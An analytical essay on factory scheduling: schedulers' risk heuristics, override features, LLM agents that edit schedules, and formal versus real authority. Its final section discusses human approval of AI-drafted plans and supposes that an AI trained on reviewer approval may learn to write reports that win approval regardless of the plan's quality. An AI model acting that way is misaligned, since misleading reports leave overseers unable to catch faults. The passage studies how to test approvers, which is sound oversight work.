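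Some of the gain came from accounting for the extra time. When the researchers added that time to the processing times in R&M, Averse-1 was only 4.8% better. The benefit ranged from 2.5% for jobs with low sensitivity to 14.2% for those with high sensitivity.

These tests favored Averse-1 because the trouble either happened exactly as predicted or not at all. A harder test of Averse-2, a later version that acts before an expected event, used forecasts that could be wrong about the event's timing and severity. Averse-2 still did 6% better than a comparison rule that allowed for the extra time, and 14% better than one that did not. When the event never happened, Averse-2 did about 1% worse, which was not a statistically significant difference.

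Averse-3 copies schedulers who leave a machine idle, or give it a less important job, before an expected stoppage. It reduced job interruptions by more than half and increased weighted lateness by less than 5%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what it costs to scrap or restart a job.

The case for test batches, the small early runs that Ralph sometimes used, is less clear. McKay and Black report these averages from a simulation:

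| | Cost if there is no problem | Cost if there is a problem | Weighted lateness if there is no problem | Weighted lateness if there is a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test batch | 2,282 | 2,540 | 129,660 | 164,030 |
| Test batch | 2,321 | 2,367 | 141,560 | 146,660 |

If there is a problem, the test batch reduces cost by 173 and weighted lateness by 17,370. If there is none, it adds 39 to cost and 11,900 to weighted lateness. It therefore lowers expected cost when the chance of a problem is above 18% (39/212), but lowers expected lateness only when the chance is above 41% (11,900/29,270). Between those two thresholds, a test batch saves money on average but makes orders later. The simulation may understate the benefit of test batches because it ran each one immediately before the main batch. Ralph ran his earlier, which left time to fix any problems.

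Writing a habit as a formula can also show where it goes too far. *Aversion scheduling in the presence of risky jobs* (2006) deals with schedulers who delay troublesome jobs and let other work overtake them. McKay and Black describe this as planning with a longer processing time than the official one. If the goal is to limit the weighted time that jobs spend in the system, and the average extra time caused by trouble is known, the best plan adds exactly that average to the official time.

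When due dates were loose and the goal was to limit lateness, a simple policy worked well in simulations. It added time equal to a fifth of the average time lost to trouble for low-risk jobs, half for medium-risk jobs and four fifths for high-risk ones. Adding more than the average helped mainly when the risk was high or poorly known.

### Nine years in one factory

McKay and Wiers also worked on software that left the judgement to the scheduler and fitted the scheduler's day. Researchers visited one factory every week or two for nine years, developing scheduling systems and changing them as the plant changed. In the assembly area, one person did the planning, scheduling and dispatching. *Integrated decision support for planning, scheduling, and dispatching tasks* (McKay and Wiers, 2003) describes a system for such a planner, covering everything from the day's work to the five-year plan.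 A job shop that supplied the assembly area had several people involved in scheduling and its own system.

The researchers began with the schedulers' vocabulary, because words such as "job", "crew" and "shift" mean different things in different factories. In one of their field studies, people described the load on a machine in four ways, for example by crew or by rate of output. The software accepted all four and converted between them. Other people reading the plan could then see how the scheduler had arrived at a figure such as 2,200 for one day.

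The systems organized their menus around when schedulers did each task. The job-shop system grouped its functions by the tasks of the day, so the scheduler could do each regular task in very few steps. The assembly system had different menus on Fridays and on the first of the month. If nobody had used it on the first, the menus later in the month were different too. This was particularly helpful when the regular scheduler was ill or on holiday and somebody else had to take over.

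A stand-in who follows the menus benefits from the regular scheduler's routine, but not from the scheduler's contacts or gossip. The menus also go out of date when a meeting moves or a forecast starts to arrive on a different day. Few firms could expect a software supplier to visit every week or two for nine years to keep the menus up to date.

### The ability to lie to the computer

In one of the field studies, a machine had two stages that were normally bolted and welded together. The job on it needed only one stage, so with a little work, people in the factory separated the two and ran a second job on the other. The scheduler needed to assign that job and print its paperwork immediately, but the database allowed only one job at a time on the machine, and there was no time to change it.

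The scheduler here needed a feature that Wiers and McKay call "the ability to lie to the computer", which lets schedulers assign work that the database rules out. The word "lie" is a little unfair, because the scheduler was right about the machine and the software's model was stricter than the factory's real limits.

The same feature would have let the poultry schedulers overload their lorries. A program cannot easily distinguish an outdated limit from one that somebody finds inconvenient. A firm could let schedulers override the data about machines but not the legal limits, though someone would first have to sort the limits into those two groups. The firm would also need to remove the special entries afterwards, or next year's capacity plan might include two machines where there is only one.

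Schedulers in the nine-year study's job shop, where people modified about 30% of the daily reports, used this feature routinely. That figure is unrelated to the 30% of data that McKay found hard to computerise. The share of modified reports is a poor measure of the system's quality, because the designers wanted changes to be easy. If the system had made changes difficult, people might have modified fewer reports, and more schedulers might have worked in Excel.

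### A plan the scheduler trusted and a manager did not

Three levels of management above the scheduler read or interpreted the plans. The scheduler had been trained in how the system made its decisions, and trusted it. The second-level manager did not, and kept questioning whether the plans were feasible. The researchers responded with special reports and a way for readers to expand or hide the information behind each decision.

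The manager may have had good reason to ask, since a plan that shows one machine doing two jobs at once looks like a mistake to anyone who has not heard about the missing bolts. An override feature makes explanations more important because the plan will sometimes contradict the official data.

The system also applied an idea from the psychologist Donald Norman, who argued that people want direct control of critical or unfamiliar problems but are happy to tell a computer what to do when the work is repetitive. The scheduler could place a single job by hand or use a function that made many decisions at once, and could change the result in either case.

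Nine years of use and adjustment is good evidence that people found the software useful. Wiers and McKay do not report whether deliveries or costs improved, and there was no comparison factory. The people who assessed the software had also helped to create it, and they had a professional interest in the subject. According to the author notes for McKay and Wiers's *Practical Production Control* (2004), McKay had been involved in developing commercial scheduling tools since 1986, and Wiers had spent years as a consultant on APS systems.

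### Agents that change a schedule on request

The main obstacle to using short-lived facts in scheduling software was the effort of entering them. Language-model agents greatly reduce that effort because they can operate other programs and write code from instructions in ordinary language. In *APEX*, Grumbach and Görlitz (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a go-between for a planner and a scheduling program. The agent turned requests into changes to the scheduling model and explained the results, while the scheduling program calculated the schedules. Both work for Qunevo, the German company behind APEX.

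The test used an invented factory with four machines and six two-step jobs. The original schedule took 80 minutes. The researchers gave the agent eight requests, three times each, starting afresh every time. One request was to take a machine out of service for the first 40 minutes, which lengthened the schedule to 105 minutes. Another was to put low production cost ahead of speed, which cut the cost from 30 units to 12 and lengthened the schedule to 150 minutes.

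The agent carried out the request correctly in all 24 sessions, with a median time of 44.5 seconds. A separate program checked that each schedule was valid, that the model contained the requested change, and that nothing else had changed. When one request brought a due date forward and raised the job's priority, the agent rightly treated the new date as a preference rather than an absolute deadline.

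Grumbach and Görlitz also asked the agent to write code for two features the scheduling program lacked. The first was an objective that squares lateness, so one job 4 hours late counts as much as 16 equally important jobs that are each an hour late. The second was a rule that shares out work evenly by an "exposure" score, which could stand for something like physical strain. The agent finished the code in six of seven attempts, and all six versions passed every check. The other attempt reached its five-minute limit before the agent submitted anything.

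The finished versions took a median of about 3 minutes for the objective and 4 minutes for the rule. Every attempt at the objective failed at first, and the agent corrected its code after seeing the error messages.

This is fast enough to change what is practical for a scheduler. Someone who has just split a machine into two could tell an agent to treat it as two machines until the evening, which would take about a minute and might remove the need to enter false data. Telling the agent to keep a certain crew off a certain job tonight would be just as easy, and nobody would have to rate every crew every day. Agents do not solve the case of the worker with the alcohol problem, though, because if the scheduler types in the reason, the conversation becomes the record that the firm wanted to avoid.

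Schedulers' real requests are often less clear than those in the test. "Go easy on the big press this morning" could mean running it slowly, giving it only short jobs, or keeping expensive material away from it. Grumbach and Görlitz left out requests that needed clarification, and they already knew the eight test requests when they prepared the agent's instructions. They recommend testing ambiguous and unfamiliar requests next and then studying planners at work.

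Other research also starts from a change that somebody has already identified. In an example from *DScheLLM* (2026), a language model is told that one step of a job will take 10 units of time instead of 5, and has to respond. The survey *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026) covers a method for factory planning that can adjust tasks, revise constraints and upgrade algorithms.

### Noticing that a change is needed

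Ralph recognized without being told that an old part might cause trouble. He would still have to do this himself even if an agent carried out every instruction perfectly.

McKay and Black consider which risks a computer could find on its own. Maintenance, routing and material records often contain planned changes with definite dates, such as a machine upgrade or a new supplier. A change due "some time next month" needs a database that can store a vague date. A program cannot predict sudden breakdowns but can respond after they happen.

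With enough history, a program could also count the changes since a part last ran. The risk is probably low if the machine and crew are the same, but a test run may be sensible if the machine has been upgraded, the material comes from a new supplier and the operator is different. This could reproduce much of Ralph's caution about old parts using records that many factories already have.

Agents can also look for problems that nobody has listed in advance. In *LLM-Guided Heuristic Design from Simulation Traces* (2026), agents studied detailed records of a simulated factory with automated vehicles, worked out for themselves what to change, and repeatedly rewrote its scheduling rules. The final rules did better than mathematical programming and several standard methods in that simulation. However, a simulation can record everything that happens in it, while a real factory's records may leave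 out events such as an overnight repair.

*LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes a simulated factory in which agents did all the production planning and coordination. One of its nine challenges was to detect silent defects. The agents needed live information about the factory's state to diagnose faults reliably. An agent that got this information only once a day would probably have the same trouble as the software at the Swedish energy company.

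Noticing more is not always better, because false alarms can do harm. Suppose 10 of a factory's 200 jobs next week will run into trouble. An agent flags 9 of them, but also flags 19 of the 190 that will be fine, so 9 of its 28 warnings, or 32%, are right. If the thresholds from the simulations applied to this factory, that accuracy would be enough to justify moving sensitive jobs away from a newly repaired machine. Running a test batch for every flagged job would lower costs but make orders later on average.

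The value of early warning also depends on how much harm a late reaction does. McKay and Black describe Hollywood and McKay's simulation of a scheduling system for computer networks. Reacting to changes reduced the expected wait from 78.5 minutes to 17.5, and anticipating them reduced it only a little further, to 15.5. Anticipating changes probably helps more in a factory, where a late reaction can mean scrapped parts or a second set-up.

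Schedulers learn much of what they know from conversation. A software agent with access to their email could pick up some of it, such as a supplier's hint that a delivery may be late. Recording phone calls and talk on the shop floor would capture more, including facts that the firm should not store. A foreman who knows he is being recorded may also stop mentioning that his crew is in a bad mood.

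AI agents have begun to appear in working factories. IndustryWeek's *Rockwell’s Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026) describes a plant whose AI ranges from long-established machine learning to new agentic systems. NVIDIA (2026) has published a design for coordinating agents that investigate production problems, such as a failed circuit board. Such agents could help a scheduler notice trouble sooner, but they can investigate a failure without helping to decide which job runs next, so these examples are only weak evidence about scheduling.

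Grumbach and Görlitz suggest that a field study could begin with shadow operation, in which the system makes plans that the factory does not follow. This would directly test whether the agent can detect problems without being told about them. Each time the scheduler changed the plan, researchers could check whether the agent had already proposed the change or could make it only after someone explained why. They would also need to check the agent's other proposals, since some might address problems that the scheduler had missed.

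## Who decided what the factory made

An agent that can rework a schedule in under a minute makes plans cheaper to produce, but producing a plan is only part of deciding what a factory does. Somebody has to say what the plan is for, and a plan that nobody follows has decided nothing. Five separate powers are involved, and different people may hold them:

- setting objectives and limits, such as which customers matter most and whether there is a night shift
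- proposing a schedule
- changing the proposal
- releasing it, which makes it the official plan
- getting it carried out

Suppose a production manager decides that avoiding late orders matters more than saving on overtime. A program drafts Tuesday's schedule, the scheduler swaps two jobs, and a supervisor persuades a reluctant crew to start the harder one. The plant director then signs the schedule at the morning meeting without reading it. The signature is the official decision about Tuesday, but unlike the other steps, it does not affect what the factory makes.

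### Four types of control

Wiers's thesis divides control over production into detailed, direct, restricted and sustained control, which Wiers and McKay describe for planners, schedulers and dispatchers. Detailed control means matching particular jobs with machines and times, and is finest in dispatching. Schedulers have direct control when their schedules go straight to the shop floor and people there turn to them for answers. Their control is restricted because they can ask for overtime or a faster delivery but mostly have to work with the materials and capacity they have. Sustained control means following the work as it happens and dealing with departures from the schedule, instead of releasing a plan and looking at it again the next day.

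Detailed control lets a scheduler propose and change a schedule, direct control lets them release it, and sustained control helps them get it carried out. Restricted control refers to the limits someone else has set. None of these four kinds of control lets the scheduler help set the objective.

Wiers and McKay call the types preliminary, and schedulers do not always stay within them. The scheduler at McKay's circuit board factory tried to change capacity, demand and the machines themselves, so his control was less restricted in practice than it was officially. Organisation charts can also mislead because a scheduler may report to a materials manager in another department but deal directly with supervisors and machine operators all day.

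### When the hierarchy does not fit the problem

The limits on schedulers usually come from hierarchical planning. Bitran and Tirupati (1989), in *Hierarchical Production Planning*, start from the many components a manufacturer has to manage to deliver the right quantities on time at an appropriate cost. Splitting the problem into levels makes it manageable. Bertrand and colleagues, for example, separate control of the flow of goods through the whole factory from control of each production unit.

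McKay, Safayeni and Buzacott reviewed hierarchical planning in 1995. Wiers and McKay draw on that review to argue that firms which adopt the approach usually end up scheduling hierarchically, whether or not it suits them. The hierarchy fixes people's official tasks, authority and responsibilities. Most firms seldom change these, so the official way of making a decision may no longer fit the decision.

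Suppose a firm sets each department's overtime once a month. On the 6th, cracked castings delay the drilling department by a day. The scheduler can see that four hours' overtime that evening would keep an urgent order on time, but the manager who approves overtime won't review capacity again until the 30th. The scheduler can let the order run late, or ask a supervisor to keep the crew on and sort out the paperwork afterwards. A scheduler who asks for the overtime has made a capacity decision that officially belongs to someone two levels higher.

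MacCarthy also asks whether continually referring decisions upwards slows them down, but gives the case for the hierarchy too, which is that it keeps plans fairly stable, protects complicated operations from too many short-term changes, and can leave each level some freedom within its limits. The case of Oerlikon Contraves, the Swiss defence supplier with the huge backlog, supports both views in part. IESE Business School concludes from it that reducing the number of planning levels is crucial, which agrees with McKay's criticism. But the company reduced them by giving the decisions to ten planners, and the production units lost the freedom to reschedule informally.

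### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. This distinction describes the difference between the scheduler's official position and what the scheduler controls. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate, but one who knows much less and wants roughly the same things does better to approve the subordinate's proposal than to risk choosing something worse. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

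This is a mathematical theory, not a study of factories, but it is easy to apply to a factory. Suppose a production manager has final authority over the schedule. The manager learns the relevant facts with probability *E*, and the scheduler learns them with probability *e*. If the manager knows the facts, the manager decides. If only the scheduler knows them, the scheduler's proposal is adopted, so the scheduler's real authority is (1 − *E*) × *e*.

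The scheduler's expected benefit in the model is:

*Eβb* + (1 − *E*)*eb* − *g*(*e*)

*b* is what the scheduler gains from getting the preferred schedule, *β* is the average fraction of that gain the scheduler still gets when the manager chooses, and *g*(*e*) is the cost of finding things out. The better informed the manager is, the less often the scheduler's own investigation matters, and the less of it is worth doing. For instance, if *g*(*e*) is *be*²/2, the scheduler does best with *e* = 1 − *E*.

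Now suppose the firm gives the manager a screen with live information from the shop floor, which raises *E* from 0.2 to 0.6.

| | Manager decides | Scheduler's proposal goes through | Neither knows the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the screen (*e* = 0.8) | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| With the screen, scheduler as diligent as before (*e* = 0.8) | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| With the screen, scheduler makes less effort (*e* = 0.4) | 60% | 16% | 24% |

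The screen moves real authority to the manager without changing anyone's formal authority. But if the scheduler then makes less effort to learn the facts, as the model predicts, somebody knows them in only 76% of cases, down from 84%. In practice, schedulers also need the facts to answer the telephone, so their effort would probably fall by less than the model predicts. If the firm had given the screen to the scheduler instead, real authority would have moved toward the scheduler.

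Aghion and Tirole list other conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, including an overloaded boss, an urgent decision, and several superiors who would all have to agree before stepping in. When a scheduler has to settle a crisis in the twenty minutes before a production meeting, managers have little time to investigate.

The theory fits factories less well when neither party knows the facts. In the model, nothing happens in that case, but a factory's machines will usually run something, most likely the plan already in the system. The software's plan can therefore take effect only because nobody knew enough to replace it.

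### The main cases compared

The table shows who held each of the five powers. The Swedish energy company is the subject of *To digitalize or not* (2022), and the automated plant is a general type. A dash means no clear evidence.

| Case | Set objectives and limits | Proposed | Changed | Released | Got it carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKay's circuit board factory | Managers and customers, in negotiation with the scheduler | Scheduler | Scheduler | Scheduler | Scheduler and line staff |
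| Factory where schedulers deleted the plan | – | Software | Schedulers, who started again | Schedulers, it seems | – |
| Fransoo and Wiers's MRP planners | – | Software | Planners | Planners | – |
| Swedish energy company | Senior managers | Software | People with urgent orders | – | Nobody reliably |
| Northern print sites | The customer and the company, by contract | Office staff | Operators | Office staff | Operators |
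| Oerlikon Contraves from 2003 | Managers | Planners, with software | Planners | Planners | Production units, under strict instructions |
| Stable automated plant | Managers and engineers | Software | Hardly anyone | Software, or a person as a formality | Machines and operators |

Schedulers or planners changed the plan in four of the seven cases and probably released it in the same four. There is no evidence in any of the cases that they set the objectives alone. The energy company case also shows that the power to propose gives little control by itself.

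When a factory lacks the capacity to fill all its orders, a scheduler who changes the order of jobs can also change what it makes. Suppose each week's orders for three pumps, A, B and C, take 20 hours per pump to fill. With 60 hours of capacity, the factory makes all three, and the scheduler decides only when. With 40 hours, one pump has to wait, and a scheduler who always puts C last stops the factory from making it, even though nobody has decided to drop it from the catalogue.

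MacCarthy would call this a capacity problem. He points out that scheduling may be trivial in an underused factory, and that the main task in an overloaded one is planning capacity, which happens at a higher level. Someone at that level should decide what happens to pump C. But three weeks may pass before complaints from C's customers reach the sales director, and until then the scheduler decides what the factory makes.

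The cases therefore suggest that the scheduler often decided what the factory made that day, regardless of what the software proposed or who signed the plan. There are four serious objections to this conclusion.

### Managers chose the measures and the software

A scheduler who works to meet a target set by someone else, or who accepts a plan from software with a built-in objective, is to some extent exercising the authority of whoever chose that target or objective. Van der Krogt and colleagues write that people in a company often want different things from a schedule, and that the group running the software project may impose its own objective. In one of their projects, a hospital's materials department wanted fewer deliveries to the wards, while the medical staff wanted never to run out of anything. Because the materials department had started the project, it was hard to convince the others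 that the model accounted for their wishes.

Limits can matter as much as objectives. At the chemical company that Larco Martinelli and colleagues studied, the marketing department set production quotas when demand systematically exceeded supply. Supply chain planners decided when plants would shut down and which plants would supply which European markets. If the pump factory had a marketing quota, the marketing department would decide what happened to pump C before the scheduler saw an order for it.

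Managers can rarely say exactly what they want. Van der Krogt and colleagues found that users could not assign weights to competing aims, so the researchers showed them several small schedules and asked which they preferred. A scheduler who chooses every morning between, for instance, a late order and an extra crew is deciding between aims that managers have not clearly ranked.

The objection is right that schedulers made their choices within limits set by managers. Managers could also withdraw that freedom, as those at Oerlikon Contraves did when they abolished the order chasers. The claim that schedulers decided what the factory made can therefore apply only within those limits.

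### Operators could depart from any schedule

The print workers rearranged their in-trays, and operators at one of the factories Kjellsdotter Ivert studied used their own priority rules. If the shop floor makes the final decision, the scheduler may have no more real authority than the manager who signs the plan. The disagreement over autonomy that Wiers studied also shows that schedulers could not assume they would be obeyed.

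But the operators' power was mostly local. A lathe operator with four jobs waiting can choose any of them, or work slowly on all four. The operator usually can't run a fifth job whose castings are still at the foundry, borrow a crew from another department, or get a customer to accept half an order. Schedulers could arrange such things because they dealt with many departments.

Operators also had little power on automated lines, where they could not reroute the work. Where they had more power, the scheduler shared authority with them and had to maintain control throughout the day, in practice by persuasion. The circuit board scheduler told the operators on the line one version of the schedule by word of mouth, which suggests that he knew he needed their cooperation.

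### The computer's draft still shaped the plan

A planner who overrides a recommendation can still be influenced by it. For example, a planner who would have ordered 100 castings without advice might order 80 after the system recommends 60. A researcher who compares the advice with the decision would record an override, even though the advice reduced the order by 20 castings. The neglect that Fransoo and Wiers found is compatible with this kind of influence. A firm could measure the influence by asking planners to write down their own figure before they see the system's.

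A draft schedule can also influence later decisions. MacCarthy writes that when resources fail or something disrupts the work, human schedulers often try to stay as close as possible to the prescribed schedule's timing, sequence or objective. A plan that software wrote on Monday may therefore still influence Wednesday's plan, even after schedulers have spent two days adjusting it.

The software's plan probably had the least influence on the schedulers who deleted it each morning, though they may still have used the software's list of orders and due dates. The plan also had limited influence in the routine that McKay and Buzacott described, because the scheduler began with the day's crises and fitted everything else around them.

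Schedulers influenced the software's options too. According to van der Krogt and colleagues, automatic schedules are rarely much better than an experienced person's, because firms have adapted production to what their human schedulers can handle. If a factory keeps its products in simple families so that one person can keep track of them, there is little for a program to improve. The software's draft schedule does have an influence, but it is hard to measure and is probably greatest for planners who correct the draft line by line.

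### Researchers chose unstable factories

This is the most serious objection to any general claim. Wiers and McKay say they concentrate on situations where sequencing is only part of the scheduling problem. They also report that most field studies before 1990 looked at highly experienced schedulers with very little computer support. Such schedulers would probably have the most authority. They think there is too little research to support general, quantitative predictions.

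At stable, automated plants that run their plans as issued, people seldom have reason to reject a schedule. They make their decisions earlier, when they choose the software's goals and what it should treat as fixed. Wiers and McKay find it very hard to imagine planning software that installs, sets and tunes itself without people making these choices.

Some factories hardly need a daily schedule for each machine. MacCarthy gives the example of just-in-time production with kanban signals, where each stage makes more parts only when the next stage has used some. The system largely regulates itself, and the difficult decisions are about its design. If an engineer decided, perhaps years ago, to allow five bins of 20 brackets between two stations, the first station must still stop whenever 100 brackets are waiting.

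The claim that schedulers had real authority therefore applies to unstable factories, where schedulers worked within limits that managers set and needed the shop floor's cooperation. The field studies cannot show how many factories are like this.

### What a scheduler needs to refuse a plan

The cases suggest that, even in an unstable factory, schedulers who are allowed to reject a plan can decide what gets made only if they also have independent information, time, the means to build an alternative, and people who will act on it.

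The circuit board scheduler knew about crews, machines and suppliers from conversations outside the planning system, so he could tell when an official plan would not work. Checking a plan against the database that produced it may catch an error in logic, but it will not show that a machine listed as available is broken.

Information is of little use if it comes too late. Aghion and Tirole give the example of external members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only when the document arrives. A scheduler who first sees the day's plan ten minutes before the shift starts is in a similar position. Operators are already setting up machines, and acting on even a justified objection may do more harm than good.

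A scheduler who rejects a plan also has to replace it. Van der Krogt and colleagues worked with a factory that made mobile network equipment and was replacing its production line with separate teams. Its schedulers had no experience of the new arrangement, in which a badly chosen order could leave some teams idle while others had a queue. They might well have distrusted a computer's plan, but they would have struggled to write a better one. The same researchers say that when a scheduler is on holiday, a scheduling program does much better than the scheduler's boss, who has more formal authority but is less able to use it. Schedulers could also lose this ability if a program made every plan for several years.

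Finally, other people have to carry out the alternative, and some of the schedulers McKay met had given up because nobody did. A manager who punishes every departure from the software's plan will have the same effect, even if the scheduler is well informed.

A refusal that meets all four conditions is effective, but it may still be a mistake. The order chasers at Oerlikon Contraves knew which orders were in trouble, spent their days on them, had a different sequence in mind and got the shop floor to follow it, but they helped to create the backlog. Approving a plan can be as much a decision as refusing one. Wiers and McKay accept that a scheduler may issue a plan known to be infeasible, but say this should be a conscious choice, not an accident or the result of a blind mandate.

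### Approving plans that an AI system drafts

Someone who approves an AI system's plans has formal authority over them, but faces many of the same limits as a factory scheduler. An approver with 200 plans to review in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, and will approve most of them on trust.

Letting the system start work before anyone reviews it saves time but weakens the review. Aghion and Tirole analyse a similar arrangement, in which a subordinate acts without approval and the boss can stop the work later, but only at some loss. The boss should step in only when continuing would lose more than stopping. If stopping a plan wastes 10 hours of work, it makes sense to allow a plan that is 8 hours worse than the best one. Fifty such plans lose 400 hours in total, even though stopping any one of them would have wasted more time than it saved.

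The comparison with schedulers no longer holds when the approver knows only what the AI system reports. Suppose 10 of 100 plans have a serious fault, and the system's reports show some sign of it in 2 of those 10. An approver who relies on the reports can recognise at most 2 faulty plans, even with a week to study each one. A scheduler who can walk to the machine or ring the supplier might find the other 8.

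An approver without this access can still demand evidence. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other party can verify, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. A test that the approver can rerun is hard, while an assurance that the plan is safe is soft. In a variant of their model, a boss who knows nothing about the options can refuse to approve anything without hard evidence that rules out the harmful one. This protects only against dangers that somebody has thought of and knows how to check for.

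In Aghion and Tirole's model, subordinates whose aims differ enough from the boss's may withhold information, because a better-informed boss would overrule them more often. The older MRP planning software has no aims of its own. Its errors come from bad data and crude assumptions, and a planner can learn to recognise them. But if developers train an AI system partly on what reviewers approve, it may learn to write reports that win approval whether or not the plan is good.

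An AI agent may also hold more of the five powers than scheduling software did. In most of the factories, a bad plan still had to get past supervisors and operators, who could see that a machine was broken. When an agent drafts a plan, revises it after an objection and carries it out through other programs, the approver keeps only the power of release and perhaps some say over the objectives, and nobody later in the process will notice what the approver missed.

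AI makes one of the four conditions easier to meet, because an approver who doubts a plan can get three alternatives within minutes, which no scheduler could have produced by hand. But alternatives from the same system and data are likely to share the same flaws. If the system's data doesn't show that a machine is broken, all three may use that machine.

An organisation can test whether its approvers are able to refuse a plan. It could include some plans with known faults, without telling the approvers, and have the system's report mention only half of the faults. Approvers who miss both the reported and the unreported faults may be short of time. Those who catch only the reported faults are reading carefully but have no independent information, so more reading time will not help.
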